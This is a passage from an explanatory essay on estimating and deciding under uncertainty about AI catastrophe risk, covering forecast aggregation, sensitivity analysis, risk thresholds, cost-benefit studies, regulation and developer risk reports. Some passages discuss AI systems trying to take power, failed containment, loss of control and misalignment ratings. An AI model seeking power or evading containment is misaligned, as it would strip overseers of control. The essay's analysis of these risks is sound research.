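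However, a single forecast of zero makes the whole result zero. Froolow had to change answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99%, so a respondent who said 99.9% counted as more certain than one who said 100%. The rule can also give inconsistent totals when a risk has parts. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe through misuse and 1% through loss of control, another gives the reverse, and only one of the two can happen. Both forecasters put the total at 11%, but combining their forecasts for each part and then adding the results gives only about 6.5%.

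Every rule has problems, so the choice depends on why the forecasters disagree. The mean works well when they hold rival theories and one of them is probably right. The geometric mean makes more sense when they have similar information and their answers scatter around the truth by large factors in both directions. SaferAI's simulation draws on each expert equally often for its final results, which amounts to taking the mean. Readers need the individual forecasts as well as the combined one, because nobody can check which rule would have been most accurate for AI catastrophes, and the highest result in the table is nearly five times the lowest.

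### The chance that the model is wrong

All of these methods assume that the model has the right form. A model may leave out a route to catastrophe, use a false theory or contain a simple mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg give a formula for including this possibility. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. If X happens, it happens either with A true or with A false, so

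P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

Each term on the right is the probability of the condition multiplied by the probability of X under that condition:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The model supplies only P(X | A). Suppose it gives one in a million, there is a 1% chance that the argument is unsound, and the risk would be 1% in that case. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001, or about 1 in 10,000

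This total is 100 times the model's figure, and 99% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Improving the model until it gave one in a billion would hardly change the total. Having someone else check the argument or build a separate model would be far more useful.

A flaw in an argument for safety doesn't mean that the danger is real, so P(X | not A) should be the risk the analyst would estimate without the argument. If that were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100, the total would be about 1.1 in a million, close to the original figure. The formula can also lower an estimate. If a model gives a 90% chance of catastrophe but has a 50% chance of being unsound, in which case the risk would be 5%, the total is 47.5%.

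P(A) is hard to choose because people who build a model rarely know how often models like it turn out to be wrong. They do have some evidence from changing a model's structure. In Barrett and Baum's fault tree, replacing one "and" with an "or" could change the chance of failed containment from 10% to 60%. In a second essay, Froolow changed the structure so that researchers could solve AI alignment either before or after the point when a catastrophe would occur, and the estimated risk fell by about a third.

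A Bayesian network can include some of this doubt as a "leak", a small probability that the outcome happens by a route nobody has modelled. If the listed routes have a combined probability of 2% and the leak is an independent 1%, the total is just under 3%. Murray and colleagues recognise that leaks matter, but set them to zero to keep their first models simple. A leak accounts only for missing routes, so it doesn't correct a mistake that makes the listed routes look more likely than they are.

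### Sensitivity analysis

An analyst can find out which uncertain inputs matter most by changing one at a time and seeing how much the result changes. Suppose a risk is estimated by multiplying three probabilities, with best guesses of 50%, 20% and 10%, which gives 1%.

| Input | Best guess | Plausible range | Total risk across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 50% | 40% to 60% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
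| Step 2 | 20% | 10% to 40% | 0.5% to 2% |
| Step 3 | 10% | 1% to 50% | 0.1% to 5% |

Better evidence about step 3 would narrow the estimate most, so research should probably start there. Similarly, in Froolow's survey, one of the questions that best separated the low-risk chains from the high-risk ones was whether people could contain an AI system trying to take power. Self-described experts put the chance that containment would fail at about three in four, while other respondents put it at about one in two.

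Changing inputs one at a time can miss dangerous combinations. Suppose two independent safeguards each fail 1% of the time, so both fail together 0.01% of the time. If one instead failed 50% of the time, the joint risk would be 0.5%, which still looks small. If both did, it would be 25%. Shapley values divide such a change fairly among the inputs. The analyst changes the inputs in every possible order, records how much each change adds to the risk, and averages the amounts for each input. Here each safeguard would account for half of the increase, or about 12.5 percentage points.

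Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the ranking of inputs by importance stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. A stable ranking shows that the model behaves consistently, and makes errors in the less important inputs easier to accept. But a badly structured model can also give a stable ranking, so stability doesn't show that the model is accurate. Sensitivity analysis also can't assess inputs that the model leaves out.

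### Ensembles of models

Weather forecasters often run several models and combine the results. Jackson and colleagues think AI risk analysts should do the same, with models that differ in structure as well as in their numbers. One method is Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that have predicted well. Suppose one model gives a certain kind of incident a 5% chance each year and another gives it 20%. With equal weights, the combined estimate is 12.5%. If three years pass without an incident, the weights become 63% and 37%, and the estimate falls to 10.6%.

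Weighting models by their past accuracy works for weather because forecasters can check their predictions every day. For extinction, the weights would hardly change. If one model gave a 0.01% chance a year and another gave 0.5%, three years without extinction would change equal weights only to 50.4% and 49.6%. The combined estimate would then depend almost entirely on the weights people chose at the start.

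An ensemble can still be useful without a reliable average. Two models may give very different figures for yearly damage but agree that one safeguard would help more than another, and someone choosing between the safeguards may not need to know which figure is right. Where the models disagree about the choice, comparing them can reveal the assumption responsible. Agreement is much weaker evidence if the models have the same origin. The eleven sets of estimates that Froolow found all rely on Carlsmith's chain, so they would all be wrong if the chain had the wrong form.

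### Intervals and sets of probabilities

Some theorists deny that an analyst must always settle on a single probability. A person might give a 50% chance of heads to a coin that thousands of tosses have shown to be fair. They might give the same chance to a coin that nobody has ever tossed and that may be heavily biased, although they know far less about it. A probability distribution over the second coin's bias records this difference, but it still averages to a 50% chance of heads on a single toss.

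The person can instead give a set of probabilities, an approach known as imprecise probabilities, which the statistician Peter Walley developed at length. For the untested coin, the set might run from 10% to 90%, with no claim that any value in it is more likely than another. If the ends of the set guide their bets, the person would pay up to 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and would sell such a ticket for 90 cents or more. Between those prices, they might do neither.

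Intervals also let an analyst show that the correlation between two events is unknown. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, the chance that both fail could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, depending on how their failures are correlated. Giving the whole interval is less precise than giving a single number, but it avoids an unsupported assumption about the correlation.

The most practical objection is that the intervals soon become too wide to be useful. If three steps each have a probability between 10% and 90%, their joint probability is between 0.1% and 72.9%. Updating on new evidence can also widen an interval. Suppose the starting interval is 1% to 50%, and a test gives a result that is nine times as likely if the danger is real. Every probability in the set rises, and the interval widens to about 8% to 90%, even though the test provided important information.

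Another objection is that the ends of the interval are just as hard to justify as a single number. An analyst who can't defend 5% may also be unable to explain why the interval starts at 1% rather than 0.1%. Defenders can reply that the interval need only be wide enough to include every reasonable view, though people will disagree about which views are reasonable. Murray and colleagues say these methods separate the two kinds of uncertainty cleanly, but they chose ordinary Bayesian networks, partly because calculating with sets of probabilities can take a lot of computing. Analysts also need a decision rule for cases where different probabilities in the set favour different choices.

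### When more detail makes an estimate worse

Dividing a risk into smaller steps helps only if people can estimate the steps much better than the whole. Suppose an expert's estimate of each step is typically too high or too low by a factor of 2. The combined estimate for *n* steps will typically be off by a factor of about 2^√n if the errors are independent, because some of them cancel out, and by 2ⁿ if they are all in the same direction.

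| Number of steps | Typical error if independent | Error if all in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 4 | 4 times | 16 times |
| 9 | 8 times | 512 times |

If the expert could estimate the whole risk directly to within a factor of 5, dividing it into four steps would improve the estimate slightly when the errors in the steps were independent. It would make the estimate much worse if the expert was consistently too optimistic, and nine steps would be worse in either case.

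Adding detail to a model can also replace good data with guesses. If records show that attackers get into a certain kind of company in 20% of attempts, estimating four ways of getting in separately will probably be less accurate than using the recorded rate. Murray and colleagues advise against dividing a step when there are data on its outcome but not on how that outcome came about. They also leave out steps that would help an attacker but aren't necessary, because multiplying by the probability of an unnecessary step makes the attack look harder than it is.

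Counting the same obstacle twice has a similar effect. Suppose a company's monitoring system would catch half of all attackers. If one expert allows for this when estimating how often attackers break in, and another allows for it when estimating how often they steal data, the model cuts the risk to a quarter instead of a half.

Some participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues doubted that current data justify very detailed models, because the results can depend heavily on numbers that nobody has good grounds for. If experts have to guess the correlations, a model with ten steps and 45 correlations can be less accurate than one that assumes independence, even if it looks more realistic, because errors in the guesses can outweigh the error they were meant to correct. In that case, an analyst may do better to use three or four broad steps, model the most obvious correlation as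 a shared cause, and give the estimate only to the nearest power of ten.

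## How can an uncertain estimate of risk guide decisions?

An estimate that could be off by a factor of ten in either direction can still be enough to decide whether to act. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and would prevent half the damage from a certain kind of attack. If estimates of the damage run from $10 million to $1 billion a year, the safeguard is worth buying even if the lowest estimate is right. If they run from $100,000 to $10 million, the answer depends on the true figure, and the buyer has to decide without knowing it.

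### Risk thresholds

One approach is to set a risk threshold in advance, which is a level of likelihood and severity above which people judge an activity unacceptable. In American aviation, a failure that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. As Murray and colleagues point out, that is one such failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. British nuclear regulators consider a plant unacceptable if a member of the public has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being killed by it, and "broadly acceptable" if the chance is below 1 in a million.

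The British limits can be applied to forecasts of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. The LEAP experts put the chance at 2%. If exactly a tenth of people died, each person's risk would be 0.2% over about 24 years, or roughly 1 in 12,000 a year, just inside the upper limit. The AIRO models' forecast of 6% gives about 1 in 4,000 a year, well over the limit. Both are far above the broadly acceptable level. This comparison is probably too lenient, because the limits apply to a single plant and societies usually tolerate less risk when the deaths would all come at once.

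*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that AI companies set limits on risk. For example, a company might decide that a new system must not raise the chance of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a stated number of percentage points. It could compare each risk estimate directly with the limit and add safeguards until the estimate fell below it.

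A company could also use a risk limit indirectly, to decide which capabilities should trigger safeguards. Suppose the limit is an increase of 0.1 percentage points a year in the chance of a major attack. Using a risk model, the company estimates an increase of 0.04 points for a system that can solve medium-difficulty hacking tasks and 0.3 points for one that can solve hard tasks, or 0.06 points if that system has strong safeguards. The company would then set its capability threshold at hard tasks and require those safeguards for any system that reaches it. Its staff could test whether each new system reaches the threshold instead of estimating the risk again.

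Koessler and colleagues prefer the indirect use for now and want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. Companies mostly use capability thresholds because they can measure capabilities much more reliably than risk. But a capability threshold that isn't derived from a risk limit might allow almost any amount of risk. Murray and colleagues make this criticism of the companies' current safety frameworks.

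With a risk threshold, a company must say how much harm it will accept before it knows what a particular decision would cost. This makes it harder to find reasons afterwards why a profitable system is safe enough. Engineers can also choose the cheapest safeguards that meet the limit. But the company has an incentive to produce a low estimate. If reasonable assumptions give anything from 0.02 to 0.5 points, a company with a limit of 0.1 can pass by choosing the assumptions that give a low result. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limits, since the public bears the risk.

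Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probabilities with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely the danger is. For instance, a regulator might require a reactor to survive the loss of any one cooling pump. Developers can't yet give comparable guarantees about AI systems whose inner workings they don't understand, so Touzet and colleagues call for research into systems that engineers could prove safe.

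### Jones's calculation of how much to spend

Unlike a threshold, cost-benefit analysis directly accounts for the cost of reducing a risk, by measuring costs and benefits in the same units. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of the people it threatened. He asks what the same willingness to pay for safety would imply for AI.

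American agencies value preventing one expected death at about $10 million. On that basis, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than GDP per person. Jones then adds assumptions about how effectively spending reduces the risk.

| Input | Main value | Range in his simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1%, once, at the end of the period | 0% to 2% |
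| Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk eliminated by spending one full year's GDP | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of an average American's remaining life | $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption | $5 million to $15 million |
| Length of the period | 10 years | 5 to 20 years |
| Value placed on future generations | None | None |

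With the main values, if a country spends a share *s* of its GDP every year for ten years, the remaining risk is

0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(10s)

Jones starts with a 1% risk from AI. No amount of money can remove half of that risk, and each year's worth of GDP spent on safety halves the remainder. Spending is at its best level when another dollar for safety is worth as much as another dollar of consumption, which Jones calculates to be at 15.8% of GDP a year. This reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with random inputs, the best level averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

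These results seem far too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. He calculates that removing all the removable risk would be worth about 0.6 years of GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and removes two-thirds of that risk, a benefit worth about 0.4 years of GDP, so the cost is about four times the benefit. This appears to be because the equation in his March 2025 draft uses ten years of spending to calculate how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption to calculate the cost.

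If the cost covers all ten years, the first dollar spent buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 0.24% under Jones's equation, or about 2.4% when the full cost is included.

This correction doesn't show that money for AI safety is wasted, because the answer depends heavily on how much risk a dollar removes, which Jones had to guess. His formula also applies the same rate of return to a small research budget as to the first part of a national mobilisation, although the best small projects might be far more effective. Jones told Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't give the exact right number.

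### Shulman and Thornley's argument

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, evaluate a list of specific measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. These include better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They estimate that the whole list would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and assume that the measures would reduce its probability this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

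1. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so in such a catastrophe each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying. Removing 0.1 points of catastrophe risk therefore removes about 0.055 points from each American's risk of death.
2. Multiplying by 330 million Americans gives about 181,500 expected lives saved.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
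4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The benefit exceeds the cost even though most of these choices lower the estimated benefit. If the risk reduction is 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate, and the other inputs are set less conservatively, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

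The result depends mostly on the assumption that the programme would reduce risk by at least 0.1 points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and arguing that the measures would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. The programme would break even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, so it fails if their minimum is too high by more than a factor of 1.6. In Jones's formula, $400 billion would reduce the risk of extinction from AI by only about 0.005 points. The two figures refer to different dangers, but a twentyfold difference for the same spending shows how little anyone knows about how much such spending reduces risk.

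The measures included in the total also differ greatly in cost. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion, so by the same arithmetic they would pay for themselves if they reduced the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. That threshold is much easier to meet, but no study could detect an effect that small.

### Small probabilities and enormous losses

Critics object that multiplying a small, poorly founded probability by an enormous loss can justify anything, so anyone with a sufficiently alarming story could demand funding. Suppose someone values every person who might ever live and expects 10 quadrillion of them. A policy with a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction would then save 10 million lives in expectation, and by this reasoning governments would have to fund it ahead of almost everything else.

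Shulman and Thornley accept a version of this objection. They argue that reasoning from the value of future generations "overshoots", because it would require extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject them. Their own analysis and Jones's main one count only the ordinary value of lives, which caps the loss. At $7 million each, the lives of all 330 million Americans are worth about $2.3 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them is worth $2.3 million. Both methods can also imply that spending isn't worthwhile. Jones notes that his equation gives zero spending if the initial risk is 0.1%.

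A small probability isn't a good reason to ignore a danger. Engineers design aircraft around failure probabilities of one in a billion, which they can do because they have long records of how parts fail. The effect of a rule to ignore every danger below 1 in 10,000 would also depend on how finely the dangers were divided. The rule would exclude all of 1,000 independent dangers that each had a 1 in 20,000 chance, although the chance that at least one occurs is almost 5%.

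The "poorly founded" half of the objection is harder to answer. If a government compares 100 proposals using very uncertain estimates and funds those with the highest estimated benefits, it will tend to pick ones whose benefits are overestimated. The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards what similar proposals have achieved, and further when the evidence is weak. But there are no such past results for proposals to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

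Sometimes a measure can be justified without relying on the uncertain estimate. Shulman and Thornley point out that a pandemic as bad as Covid-19 happens about once a century and that Covid-19 cost the United States around $16 trillion. Reducing the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the cost of the pandemic measures they propose. A government could fund those measures without believing any forecast about human extinction. Some AI safeguards might be justified in a similar way, for example if they reduced ordinary cybercrime enough to cover their cost. There is no comparable record of past losses for measures aimed only at loss of control, so the case for them still depends on judgement.

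### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Under deep uncertainty, people can't agree on the probabilities or even on the right model. Consider an invented choice between three policies, where each figure is the yearly cost of the policy plus the expected harm that remains, in billions of dollars:

| Policy | If the mild model is right | If the middle model is right | If the severe model is right |
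|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 1 | 20 | 200 |
| Compulsory tests and safeguards | 3 | 8 | 40 |
| Halt development | 30 | 31 | 35 |

Someone who gives the mild model a 98% chance and the others 1% each would choose no new rules, which would have an expected cost of $3.2 billion, slightly less than the $3.4 billion for tests and safeguards. But a small change in these probabilities would reverse the choice. If the severe model had a 2% chance and the mild one 97%, tests and safeguards would be cheaper by more than $1 billion.

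**Robust decision making**, a method from researchers at RAND, looks for a policy that performs acceptably across many models. One measure of performance is regret, the gap between a policy's result and the best available under the same model. The largest regret is $165 billion for no new rules, $29 billion for a halt, and $5 billion for tests and safeguards, so the last policy is the most robust. In practice, analysts test each policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, find the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. Decision-makers can then judge whether those conditions are believable, which may be easier than giving them an exact probability.

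The main objection is that the choice of models replaces the choice of probabilities. If an analyst adds an extreme model in which tests and safeguards lead to $500 billion of harm and a halt leads to $40 billion, the halt becomes the most robust policy. If the analyst leaves out the severe model, the halt looks much worse. Deciding which models to include is a rough judgement of probability, even if nobody writes down a number.

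**Precautionary rules** put more weight on avoiding the worst outcome. Under one strict version, decision-makers choose the policy whose worst result is least bad. In the table, that is the halt, at $35 billion. Another version requires developers to show that a system is acceptably safe before they build or release it. A milder version only rules out using a lack of scientific certainty as an excuse to delay protection.

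Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, has argued that strict precaution contradicts itself, because restrictions have dangers too. Shulman and Thornley mention that very cautious regulation could deprive people of cures. Jones's earlier work compared faster growth from AI with a one-time risk that it would kill everyone, and found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. Defenders of precaution can reply that a society can reverse a delay but can't recover from extinction. That is a good reason to treat the two errors differently, but it doesn't show how long a delay is worth accepting, because the deaths of people waiting for a cure are irreversible too.

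The table shows why people who agree on the evidence may still disagree about policy. With the first set of weights, minimising expected cost favours no new rules, minimising regret favours tests and safeguards, and guarding against the worst case favours a halt.

### When more information is worth buying

A decision-maker can also postpone a choice to gather evidence. The value of information is how much the expected result improves when they can learn something before choosing.

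Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new system is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous system would do $10 billion of damage, and safeguards that prevent all of it cost $600 million. Without further evidence, the company should buy the safeguards, because they cost less than the expected damage of $1 billion. With a perfect test, the company would buy them only if the system was dangerous, which would reduce their expected cost to $60 million. The test would therefore be worth up to $540 million.

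A realistic test might catch 90% of dangerous systems and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. It would flag the system 18% of the time, so safeguards would cost $108 million on average. The system also has a 1% chance of being dangerous and passing the test, which adds $100 million of expected damage. The total expected cost is $208 million, so this test is worth up to $392 million.

If the company had started with a 50% chance that the system was dangerous, the test would move that estimate to 90% or 10%, a much bigger change than before. But the safeguards would be worth buying even at 10%, so the company would buy them whatever the result, and the test would have no value for this decision.

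The conditional trees described earlier measure how much the answer to a question would change a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk. A policymaker also needs to know whether the new estimate would change a decision. Murray and colleagues suggest using risk models to find the evaluations that would reduce uncertainty most. This is a sensible first filter, after which an analyst can drop any evaluations that wouldn't affect a decision.

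### Why models can disagree on size and agree on the remedy

When an estimate multiplies several factors together, halving one factor halves the total, whatever the others are. Suppose two models of AI-assisted fraud give expected losses of $100 million and $10 billion a year because they use different numbers of attackers. One proposed measure halves the attackers' chance of success, and another reduces the number of attempts by 20%. The first measure prevents more loss in both models, so a government with money for only one can choose without knowing which estimate is right.

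An uncertain estimate of risk can't settle whether to fund the better measure at all, because the answer depends on which model is right. If the measure costs $200 million a year, that is more than the $50 million of losses it prevents in the first model but far less than the $5 billion it prevents in the second.

The ranking can also change if the models have different structures. Suppose that in a third model, AI agents acting without a human attacker cause 90% of the harm. The first measure, which only makes human criminals less successful, would then reduce the total harm by 5%. The other measure would still reduce it by 20% if it limits everyone's use of the system, including use by agents.

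### Current law and government practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on the most advanced models, requires each company that signs to state in advance which risks it would accept, divide them into tiers, and describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. It may give this estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution.

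Before a company puts a model on the European market, it identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes two parts of the analysis, risk modelling and risk estimation, as a major advance on earlier company practice. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must estimate the probability and severity of every risk they identify.

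The Code accepts qualitative estimates, so a company can comply without giving a percentage. It also calls for "state of the art" modelling without defining it, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what the state of the art is. The preamble gives the precautionary principle a modest role. Under it, companies should take account of current trends in AI development and use when data are too poor for a complete assessment.

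California's SB 53 requires developers to set thresholds for catastrophic risks and publish their assessments and safeguards. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. SB 53 gives a number for severity but refers only to a "foreseeable and material" risk when it comes to probability, so two companies could apply very different probability limits and both comply.

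The 2025 edition of the British government's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues cite, is closer to a numerical assessment. It places threats from pandemics to cyberattacks on a grid of probability bands and impact categories. A reader can see, for instance, that one threat is roughly ten times as likely as another without having to trust an exact figure. But a single position for a cyberattack doesn't show how much AI adds to the risk, which an AI regulator would need to know.

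### What developers publish

Anthropic rates overall risk in words in its risk reports, which are among the most detailed that any AI developer has published. In February 2026, it rated the risk of harmful actions by its model Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The 186-page August report covers four kinds of threat, and Anthropic rated none of them above "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

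A change in a risk rating from "very low" to "low" shows the direction of the change but not its size. If "very low" means 1 in 100,000 and "low" means 1 in 10,000, the risk has increased tenfold and may still be acceptable. If "low" can mean 1 in 100, the risk would be unacceptable under almost any threshold used elsewhere. A news report carried by the broker Webull says Anthropic thought its arguments would probably still support "very low", but chose the more cautious rating because it was less certain. "Low" therefore combines an estimate of the risk with the company's confidence in that estimate, and a reader can't separate the two.

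The evidence behind a rating can be thin. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its rating of "very low" for the risk from AI that automates research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that most of Anthropic's tests were saturated, so the company had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. By August the rating was "low", and according to rud.is, the company expressed less confidence in it because its best tests had saturated.

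The August report also disclosed that a safeguard had failed. Anthropic uses automatic filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters didn't run on those 133 million conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Any risk estimate from those months that assumed the filters covered all use of the models was based on a false premise, whether it was a rating in words or a percentage. But a published risk model with a separate probability that the filters fail would have let outsiders change that number and recalculate the risk, instead of waiting for the company to revise its rating.
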